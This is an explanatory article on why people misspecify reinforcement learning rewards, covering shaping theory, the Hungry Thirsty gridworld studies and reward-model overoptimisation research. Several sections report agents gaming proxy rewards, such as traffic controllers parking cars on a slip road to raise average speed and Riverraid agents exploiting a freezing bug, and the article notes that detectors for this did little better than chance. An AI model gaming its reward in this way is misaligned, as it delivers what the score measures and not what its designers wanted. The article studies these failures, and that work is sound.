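# Why non-specialist reward designers misspecify reinforcement learning objectives

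## Reward functions and the ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain as high a score as it can. The program, called an agent, receives a number after each action, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used the method to control robots, play Go and Dota, and further train language models. In each case a person first has to write the rule that produces the score, and people often write rules that do not capture what they want. Training can then raise the score and still produce the wrong behaviour.

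Some people who write reward functions have no training in reinforcement learning. For example, a physician or a lawyer may write one for a language model. Experiments can test whether they make more mistakes than specialists do, but readers need to know what the mistakes are to understand the experiments.

### Policy, reward and return

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses what to do in each situation. Training changes the policy. The *reward function* gives a number to each step. In the notation of OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, the reward at step t is R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which means that it can depend on the situation (the "state") before the action, on the action, and on the state that follows. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish:

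return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and at lower values later rewards count for less. Since outcomes usually depend partly on chance, the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return.

The discount factor, γ, helps determine which behaviour is best. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes an agent that can circle either of two loops forever. One gives a reward of 1 at once and then nothing on the way back; the other gives nothing at first and then 2. The first loop has the higher return when γ is below 0.5, and the second when it is above 0.5. Knox also calculates how quickly future rewards lose value at ten steps a second, a common rate in automated driving. With γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for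 a tenth of its value, and one a minute away counts for next to nothing. With γ = 0.9, the value falls to a tenth in 2.2 seconds.

The learner maximises total reward because a step that earns nothing may be the only way to a large reward later. The designer therefore has to judge rewards by their totals over a whole run, as Knox shows by comparing two drives. A designer gives a car +1 for each stretch of road it covers and −1 for a crash. Each number looks right on its own, but a car that covers four stretches and then crashes ends with 4 − 1 = 3, while a car that stays parked ends with 0. Training on this reward favours the drive that crashes. To fix this, the designer has to know how many +1s a car can collect before it crashes, which can't be learned from the crash step alone.

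### Why designers do not simply pay for success

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, measured separately from the reward function where it can be measured. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) write it as a function M that gives one number to a whole run, based on, for example, whether the robot reached the goal or the player won. The simplest reward copies M, giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, and it follows the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that a reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

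An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so with a sparse reward it may never succeed, in which case every run returns zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that an agent that starts with low estimates of its actions' values can need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal once. So designers turn to a *dense reward*, which also gives reward for intermediate steps. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto do this, giving one of the agents in their textbook a bonus for exploring.

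Some per-step rewards match the objective. If an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, its return is the negative of the time it took, so maximising the return means getting there fast. Knox recommends rewards of this sort, whose total a person can describe in words. If the designer instead gives +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, the total counts steps towards the goal, and an agent can accumulate them by stepping back and forth without ever arriving.

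### The shaping theorem

Adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and the back-and-forth problem has occurred in practice. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the main theorem about shaping, quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

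Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form of bonus that cannot cause this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state, rather like a height on a map. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in height:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was.

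Klassen's toy example shows why. A bicycle stands in a row of four places, each move earns −1, and the last place leads to a goal worth 100. There is no discounting. With a plain bonus of 3 for each forward move, a forward move earns +2 and a backward move still earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back and can repeat this forever. Suppose instead that the bonus is the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places and 9 for the goal. A forward move again earns −1 + 3 = +2, but a backward move earns −1 − 3 = −4, so going forward and back loses 2, as it did without a bonus. The intermediate potentials cancel along any route, so every route from the first place to the goal earns the same extra 9. With discounting, the value of every action in state s drops by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change.

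Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Even adding the same constant to the reward at every step is risky. Knox explains that this is harmless when all runs from a given state have the same length, a condition that most tasks ending in a goal or a failure do not meet.

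However, the theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, so if that reward was wrong, the error remains. It also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its first estimate of each state's value, and a poor first estimate can slow learning. In a test on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping, though the potential-based terms were much more robust to rescaling. Knox adds that people who invoke the theorem often overlook its assumptions, including a finite table of states.

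### The trial-and-error loop

Most reward functions come out of a cruder procedure than this theory suggests. Knox describes four steps:

1. Write a candidate problem, including its reward function.
2. Pick a learning algorithm.
3. Train a policy.
4. If the behaviour looks wrong, edit the problem (usually the reward) and train again.

Of 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

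In this loop, the designer judges the reward function only by the policy that one algorithm found with one group of settings in a limited amount of training. That policy may look good only because the algorithm has not yet found a worse behaviour with a higher return, or it may look bad because the algorithm is weak, even though the reward is fine. In both cases, the loop leads the designer to focus on the reward and check whether the next run looks better.

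### The Hungry Thirsty gridworld

Several studies of reward design use the same small test task because its true objective is known exactly and a reward function for it consists of only four numbers. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced the task in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* to make the point that, in evolution, the score that measures an animal's success can differ from the rewards that drive its learning. They kept the score fixed, searched automatically over 3,240 reward functions, and found that the best one did not simply copy the score. The rules given here come from a later adaptation by Booth and colleagues.

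The agent moves on a 6 × 6 or 4 × 4 grid in which walls block some moves. Food lies in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating removes hunger for a single step. Drinking works only at the water and removes thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking helps only by allowing the agent to eat.

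A reward function for this task gives one number to each combination of hunger and thirst, always in the same order:

| Position | State of the agent | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hungry and thirsty | 0 |
| 2 | hungry only | 0 |
| 3 | thirsty only | 1 |
| 4 | neither | 1 |

The sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], reproduces the score. The third entry is 1 because the agent can become thirsty again on the same step that it eats.

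The task gets harder as the food and water get farther apart. There are twelve ways to place them in the corners, and the distance between them ranges from 3 to 9 steps on the small grid and from 5 to 16 on the large one. An agent that has just drunk has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of going 3 steps without getting thirsty, a 39% chance of going 9, and a 19% chance of going 16. When the corners are far apart, the agent usually gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to go back for water.

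### Three faults

An *invalid reward* is a reward function whose best policy is not the behaviour the designer wanted. Suppose someone writes [−1, 0.5, 0.5, 1] for Hungry Thirsty, giving −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of them, and 1 for being neither. This ranks the states sensibly. But if food and water are 9 steps apart, a lucky round trip from the water earns 0.5 on each of the 9 steps out, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −1 on each of the 9 steps back, for a total of 5.5 over 28 steps. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 on every step, or 14 over the same time, but its true score is zero because it never eats.

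Booth and colleagues check for this fault without relying on a learning algorithm. They compute an approximately optimal policy for the reward directly from the rules of the grid and compare its score with that of the best policy under the sparse reward. They consider a reward to encode the task only if it passes in all twelve placements. The check requires a small world with known rules, which practical projects seldom have.

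An *overfit reward* works with the learning algorithm and settings on which its designer tuned it, and worse than an alternative across others. Booth and colleagues borrow the definition from ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training data and fail on new data. Call an algorithm, its settings and the task together a learning context. Let D₁ be the contexts the designer tried and D the wider range. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists such that

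average M with r₁ on D₁ > average M with r₂ on D₁, and
average M with r₁ on D < average M with r₂ on D.

In their simulations, for example, the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] worked well for a learner at a discount factor of 0.8 but badly at 0.99. A reward can be both valid and overfit if its best policy is the right one but only some algorithms find it. Changing the discount factor can reveal that a reward is invalid or that it is overfit, since the discount factor also helps determine which policy is best.

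A *missing side condition* is a requirement that the designer holds but did not write into the reward. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room loses no reward by knocking over a lamp on the way. Knox lists such omissions as a source of harmful side effects. If the best policy breaks the unwritten condition, the reward is also invalid by the definition above. This kind of invalidity is harder to catch, because a designer who forgot the lamp in the reward has probably forgotten it in the measure of success too, so comparing the two will show no discrepancy. The fault cannot occur in Hungry Thirsty, because its score is stipulated to cover everything that matters. Results from this gridworld are therefore relevant to invalid and overfit rewards but provide little evidence about forgotten conditions.

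### Graders for language models

*Reinforcement fine-tuning* applies the same method to an existing language model. In Knox's mapping, the agent observes the prompt and any earlier text, and its action is the response, but his slide has three question marks for the reward. A person supplies the reward with a *grader*, which may be code, a comparison with a reference text, or another model that scores the answer, often by a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with weights. This differs from the better-known training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and an algorithm infers a score from their choices. When a grader scores one finished answer, there are no later steps to add up, so the error in the parked-car example largely disappears. An additive rubric can reintroduce a version of it, because an answer can fail the one criterion that matters and make up the points on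 minor ones. Designers can also forget side conditions as easily as before.

### Who the studies observed

The research covers three groups of people. *RL specialists* have studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Booth and colleagues accepted anyone who had researched its methods, used them in research, or passed an in-depth course on the subject. *Lay participants* have neither that training nor special knowledge of the task. *Domain experts*, such as physicians or lawyers, are skilled in the task but have no training in reinforcement learning.

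Writers often apply a finding about one group to another, partly because "expert" can mean either. The "experts" in Booth and colleagues' study are RL specialists, many of them doctoral students, but readers who see "experts write invalid rewards" in a discussion of medical graders will think of doctors. Booth and colleagues themselves conclude that "most people" are ineffective reward designers, although everyone they observed had training in RL. A physician may know side conditions of a treatment that no RL specialist has heard of, yet may never have seen a discounted sum, so neither group's record reliably predicts the other's.

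## Simulations: how much one good training run shows

A designer working by trial and error may settle on a reward after one good training run. Booth and colleagues used simulations to measure how far such a result carries over to other algorithms and settings. A good result can also mislead because behaviour can get worse as training continues, a problem that other experiments have examined in traffic simulators, video games and language models.

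### Ranking 5,196 rewards

The definition of an overfit reward refers to a wide range of learning contexts, which nobody can list in full, so Booth and colleagues compared contexts in pairs. For each pair, they checked whether a reward in the best quarter in one context could land in the worst quarter in the other, whether the best reward differed between the two, and whether the ranking of all the rewards in one predicted the ranking in the other.

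They built the rewards by putting one of nine values (0, ±0.05, ±0.1, ±0.5 and ±1) in each of the four positions and removing combinations that obviously fail, which left 5,196. They trained agents on each reward with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward expected from each action in each state and corrects one entry after every step. They tried discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and, separately, learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25, which set how far each correction moves the entry. This gave four settings. In each, they trained ten agents per reward for 2,000 episodes per agent, or about 208,000 agents in all.

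Neural-network algorithms take longer to train, between 3 and 11 minutes per agent, so the team used only 107 rewards for them. Trained participants in another part of the study had written these rewards by hand, and all of them make the right behaviour optimal at least when food and water are close. The team compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, DDQN, A2C and PPO, over 5,000 episodes. DDQN learns the same kind of estimates as Q-learning but from a store of past experience. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly from recent experience, and PPO limits the size of each change.

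In both parts, an agent's score was the number of steps it spent without hunger during all of training. A reward's score was the average score of its ten agents.

### Kendall's tau

Booth and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of reward pairs in the same order in both contexts, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if three rewards rank A, B, C in one context and B, A, C in another, only A and B switch order, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, which gives the last column here.

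| Contexts compared | Rewards | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | about 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | about 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | about 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | about 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | about 50% |
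| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

If a designer compares two of the 5,196 rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 and keeps the better one, that reward would still be better at 0.8 only about 54% of the time, which is close to chance. PPO and A2C agreed most on which rewards were better, and the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best of the 107 for both. No other two algorithms shared a best reward.

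### How a setting can undo a reward

The correlations alone don't explain why a reward that works in one setting fails in another, but two of the extreme cases are simple enough to work out.

The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] did well at a discount factor of 0.99 and failed at 0.5. Under this reward, a thirsty agent that drinks moves from a state with a reward of −0.05 per step to one with −0.1, so drinking is worthwhile only because it can lead to food. On the 6 × 6 grid the food is at least five steps away, and at a discount factor of 0.5 a reward five steps away counts for 1/32 of its value. The agent then gets a higher return by staying thirsty and never eating. The reward is therefore invalid at this discount factor, and a better learning algorithm would not fix that.

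The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], mentioned earlier, fails in the opposite direction, at a discount factor of 0.99. It equals a constant −1 plus a bonus of 1.1 for every step on which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so the constant does not change which policy is best. The problem is probably that the agent learns too slowly. An agent that earns −1 forever has a discounted total of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. If the table of estimates starts at zero, as is common, Q-learning at 0.99 must lower its estimates a long way before the bonus stands out, and 2,000 episodes may be too few.

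So the low correlations between discount factors mix rewards that become invalid at another setting and rewards that are merely slow to learn there.

### One reward, two algorithms

The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], which ranks the four states in a sensible order, shows the clearest difference between algorithms. With DDQN it scored 232,055, or about 46 steps without hunger in an average 200-step episode. With A2C it scored 107, or about one such step every 47 episodes. Both algorithms used a discount factor of 0.99.

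The second entry may be the cause. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets a reward of 0.2 per step, or 40 per episode, while one that stays hungry and thirsty throughout gets −20. An agent that discovers water before it learns about food therefore has a reason to stay there. A2C learns only from its recent behaviour, so once it settles at the water it rarely finds food again. DDQN replays old experience and takes some actions at random, so it has more chances to discover that eating gives five times the reward. This explanation is a guess from the numbers, but it fits A2C's near-zero score.

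A designer who happened to use DDQN would have been pleased with this reward and might have stopped there, but with A2C she would probably have discarded it.

Booth and colleagues highlighted this reward because its gap was so large. A gap chosen for its size usually shrinks when measured again, and this one did when they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. For each algorithm, they calculated a range that should contain the true average 90% of the time. The range for DDQN was 94,790 to 182,944, below the original average of 232,055. The range for A2C was −29,040 to 59,114. (A count of steps can't be negative, but the formula puts the same margin on both sides of the average.) The midpoints are about 139,000 and 15,000, so a gap of more than 2,000 to 1 became one of about 9 to 1. The difference is still large and statistically significant, but the first figures exaggerated it, even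 though each was already an average of ten agents.

### How much weight the rankings bear

The team also reran the nine most extreme Q-learning cases with 1,000 agents per reward and setting. In all nine, the ranges for the two settings did not overlap. This shows that changing only the discount factor or learning rate can turn a good reward into a bad one. However, these cases were the extremes of a search over thousands, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. The claim that it is common depends on the correlations, which are harder to interpret.

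One difficulty is that the score adds up performance over all of training, so it partly measures how fast an agent learns. Suppose one reward gets the agent to 60 steps without hunger per episode after 200 of the 2,000 episodes, another gets it to 100 steps after 1,200 episodes, and both agents then stay at those levels. The fast learner totals 108,000 and the slow one 80,000, although the slow one is better by the end of training. Designers often judge the finished agent. In a survey of practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 18 of 24 did so by watching it after training. Rankings of finished agents might agree more or less across settings than the published rankings do.

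Many of the 5,196 rewards may also be poor. Nine values in four positions make 6,561 combinations. Booth and colleagues write that they removed rewards that pay "hungry only" at least as much as each of the two states in which the agent has just eaten, because such rewards favour endless drinking. That rule would leave 3,996 rewards. Exactly 5,196 remain under a weaker rule, which removes a reward only if both hungry states pay at least as much as both of the others. If they applied the weaker rule, 2,400 of the 5,196 rewards (46%) pay one of the hungry states at least as much as any other state, so an agent can do no better than to stay in it.

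Although the order among poor rewards is largely noise, having so many of them should raise the correlations. Agents trained on these 2,400 rewards should eat little in any setting, which would put those rewards at the bottom of every ranking. That alone would give a tau of about 0.5, even if the other 2,796 came out in a new random order each time. The reported values are between 0.04 and 0.12, so either many agents ate in spite of their rewards, or the calculation differed from the printed description. The paper also gives a p-value of 0.07 for a tau of 0.04 over 5,196 rewards, when it would normally be far below 0.001. The code and data are public, so someone could check. Until then, the "uncorrelated" finding is weaker than the findings from the reruns.

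The reruns of the winners give a milder picture. At a discount factor of 0.99 the best of the 5,196 rewards was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. These are its ranges over 1,000 agents, beside those of the reward that won the original search in each other setting:

| Setting | Winner at 0.99 | Winner of the search in that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 | 90,442 to 105,710 | the same reward |
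| Discount factor 0.8 | 99,649 to 114,917 | 80,029 to 95,298 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 93,017 to 108,286 | 91,071 to 106,339 |
| Learning rate 0.25 | 46,150 to 61,419 | 69,028 to 84,297 |

Someone who found this reward at 0.99 would have lost no performance by switching to either of the other discount factors. At 0.8 it even beat the reward that had ranked first, which had probably been lucky, since it was picked from thousands based on only ten agents. A higher learning rate did hurt its performance. The second-best reward at 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], the one that collapses at 0.5. So some rewards do carry over to other discount factors, but the scores at 0.99 did not show which of these two would.

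Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one that defines the real problem and one that is tuned along with the algorithm. The designer can tune the second version freely and judge every agent by the first, but this helps only if the first version is right.

### Luck between identical runs

Two training runs with the same reward, algorithm and settings can end differently. The program uses random numbers to set the network's starting weights and choose exploratory actions, and a number called the *seed* determines the sequence of random numbers. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents trained on Atari games, notes that an agent with unlucky starting weights or early actions may settle into a poor habit and never reach a high reward.

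Research on this problem dates mostly from 2017 to 2019. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) trained agents several times, changing only the seed. On Half-Cheetah, a standard test with a simulated running robot, averages of different groups of runs could look as if they came from different algorithms. The paper also points out that several well-known codebases included tools for searching for the best seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson and colleagues, found a similar result. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) summarises that result as showing that when ten runs of one algorithm are split into two groups of five, the two average curves can look like different methods. All the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

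They also found large differences between implementations of nominally the same algorithm. With the same network size, one codebase's version of the TRPO algorithm scored 2,980 on the robot task Hopper, while another's scored 1,243. A designer who switches software libraries may therefore see her reward succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to it.

Trial-and-error design makes this worse because the designer keeps whatever worked best. Suppose she makes five edits to a reward, none of which has any effect, and trains once after each. Counting the original, she has six runs that differ only by luck, and each is equally likely to be the best. So five times out of six she will end up with an edited reward and think that her edits helped. Training several agents on each version would expose the mistake, but it takes several times as much compute.

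### A rising curve and a falling objective

All the comparisons so far rely on the true score. A designer without that score may look at the reward curve instead. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, 6 of 24 practitioners said they had judged their rewards by plotting the return from the reward they were editing, though some may also have used other checks.

That curve is almost certain to rise, because the algorithm is designed to raise it. Under the invalid reward [−1, 0.5, 0.5, 1] from the previous section, an agent that wanders hungry and thirsty earns about −200 per episode and occasionally eats. As it learns to stand at the water and drink, its return climbs to 100 while its true score falls to zero. Returns from two versions of a reward are also on different scales. Multiplying every number in a reward by ten makes the curve rise ten times as much without changing the best policy.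 Later experiments examine the separate question of whether people can tell from watching an agent that training has helped.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured them on a separate true reward, varying the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size.

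In one traffic task, a program controls cars joining a motorway. The true objective included a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway never had to brake, which raised the average speed, but the passengers on the slip road were stuck, so the average commute got longer.

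The sudden drops appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes. A designer would therefore see one when she took a reward that had worked in a pilot with a small network and used it in a full-scale run with a large one, not during a single run. For Riverraid, Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training. The true reward was for survival and smooth movement, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Proxy and true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward declined as training continued. They list what appears to be the same proxy among the four that did no harm as networks grew, so a test with larger networks would have missed the fault.

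Checking in advance that the proxy agrees with the true objective may not prevent this. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two over 30 runs, for an agent less than 1% of the way through training and for the trained agent. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive at both points, yet the true reward often fell. The correlation was lower for the trained agent, which makes sense because a correlation describes only the situations the agent gets into. An agent that has barely started training seldom parks on the slip road for a whole episode, so its behaviour rarely brings speed into conflict with commuting time.

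These results do not give a rate of failure for real rewards, because the researchers made the proxies wrong on purpose. Not every proxy did harm. When they rewarded Riverraid agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, agents with larger networks flew better, lived longer and scored more points in the game. Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. The researchers also tested automatic detectors that compared each new agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five test sets.

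### Over-optimising a learned reward

When language models train on human preferences, the score usually comes from a network called a *reward model*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise against such a model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices, then optimised language models against the proxies. They could then use the gold model to find the true score of any answer.

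They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With both, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept going up. Gao and colleagues described the gold score by formulas in d, the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the policy has moved from where it started:

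best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, so a designer who goes twice as far as the peak loses the whole gain. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data for n up to 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it at up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

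Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may go on favouring length after extra length stops helping. The same can happen with a rule that a person writes by hand, since she has in mind the answers she has already seen, and optimisation leads to others. By contrast, if the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on selecting lucky noise, so the gold score would lag behind the proxy but never go down. If noise and gold score varied equally, each point gained on the proxy would bring half a point of true gain on average.

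In these experiments, larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones, unlike the larger networks in the study by Pan and colleagues. The gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But the experiments compared only these two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. Their set-up also leaves out the gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they want.

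*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to newer methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. Quality, measured by GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score, again rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the curve well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

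In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the largest achievable true gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy (the square of d above). Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation can't increase the true gain and may reduce it.

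The part of the formula that depends on data fitted the measurements closely, explaining between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. It still fitted well when random noise had reversed a third of the comparisons, but for the smallest proxies a plain log M fitted about as well. Under either formula, the score improves slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

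Aouad and colleagues picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, or reweighted those answers to imitate training, but did not train any language model by reinforcement learning. They list tests with human preferences and real training as future work. Their formula also needs the number of comparisons, which a handwritten rubric or handwritten grading code doesn't have. Someone who writes such a grader can't use the formula to decide when to stop, so she needs a separate measure of quality to check during training.

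## Observation: trained specialists designing a reward

The simulations show how a reward can fail when the algorithm or settings change, but they didn't involve people designing rewards. Booth and colleagues also surveyed people who design rewards in their work, then watched 30 RL specialists design one for Hungry Thirsty. Everyone in both groups had experience in the field.

### What practitioners reported

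Twenty-four people completed the survey. They worked in the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies or at two US research universities, and all had designed a reward function in the past year. Half had most recently designed one for a robotics task, and eight for a gridworld.

Twenty-two of the 24 had refined that reward by trial and error (the 92% mentioned earlier). Knox gives a similar figure for research on automated driving. Eight papers' authors described their design process to his team by email, and all had used trial and error.

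Respondents could choose several answers when asked how they wrote the first version of their reward. Fifteen used intuition about how the agent would learn, fifteen started from a reward someone else had written, and thirteen built in knowledge of how the agent should behave. Only ten specified a performance objective, so the other fourteen began without writing down what would count as success.

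Seven of them said they had seen the agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. Thirteen had edited the reward because performance levelled off too low, and eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason. Four had seen no bad behaviour. A poor reward and a poor training setup can both cause a plateau, so people had to guess which one to change. Other agents may have exploited loopholes that nobody noticed.

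The sample is small, and participants volunteered and were offered a raffle for a $15 gift card. It can't give a precise rate for the field, but since 22 of the 24 used trial and error, the practice is almost certainly common.

### The session

After two pilot sessions, Booth and colleagues ran the study with 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four US research universities. Each session took an hour, and 19 of the 30 were in person. Participants thought aloud while an experimenter took notes and occasionally asked what they were trying to do. They received $40 each, and the team promised another $10 to anyone whose submission ranked in the top ten when the team trained an agent on it.

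Participants worked in a notebook, a page that combines text with runnable code. It contained the rules of Hungry Thirsty and a short animation. Participants then chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor, and could spend their time on any of these. The researchers randomised whether the reward or the algorithm came first in the notebook, so as not to nudge people towards editing rewards.

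Participants designed the reward by setting four numbers between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.05, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could apparently also multiply all four by a scaling factor, since two participants talked about its size and some recorded rewards go up to 100.

While an agent trained, the notebook graphed the true score in each episode, the return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could stop training early. Afterwards they could watch the agent for an episode or look back at the graphs and settings of earlier attempts. They had to train at least three agents, though the experimenter told them they could train the same one three times. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination and answered five closing questions.

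The first 12 participants used the 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 the 4 × 4 grid.

### Rewards that worked only at short distances

Booth and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each submitted reward, using the participant's discount factor. They then ran the policy for 100 episodes and counted the reward as valid for a placement of food and water if the average score was the same as under the sparse reward.

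| Valid rewards | 6 × 6 grid | 4 × 4 grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and water in adjacent corners | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Food and water in opposite corners | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Sixteen of the 30 specialists (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task. Five of those rewards were wrong even for the easy placements. The other eleven were right when the water was close to the food but wrong when it was far away. With only 30 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

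The notebook's design may have kept some of them from noticing this fault. Each new agent got a random placement of food and water and kept it throughout training. Four of the twelve placements put them in opposite corners, so someone who trained four agents had about a one in five chance (2/3 to the fourth power) of never seeing the hard case. Random placement also made comparisons between runs misleading. If the first reward got a near placement and the second a far one, the second would look worse even if it was better. Participants knew from the instructions that placement was random, but few could have trained enough agents to average out its effect. On the researchers' own machine, 5,000 episodes took about 3 minutes with DDQN, 7 with PPO and 8.5 with A2C.

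The check also tests the four numbers and the discount factor together. A participant who wrote four good numbers but picked a low discount factor could fail it, because the agent would not value food many steps away. Booth and colleagues do not separate these failures from those caused by the numbers.

### Ranking states instead of adding up totals

To find out why the rewards failed, the researchers used thematic analysis, a qualitative research method. They briefly summarized every statement in the transcripts, grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes, and then grouped those into 10 broad ones.

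Twenty-five of the 30 participants (83%) at some point set reward values by judging how good it is to be in each state. P25, for example, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get the maximum of 1, that being both is worst and should get −1, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. P25 therefore chose [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] for hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither, respectively. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. P25 also gave −0.35 to an agent that has just eaten and become thirsty, although that step counts as a full success under the true score.

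Training maximises total reward, so a state with a modest reward can be better than one with a high reward if the agent can stay in the first with little penalty but must incur penalties to reach the second. Only nine participants (30%) mentioned anything of this kind, such as how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state. P5, for example, noticed that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too high, because the agent would incur it on every step back to the water.

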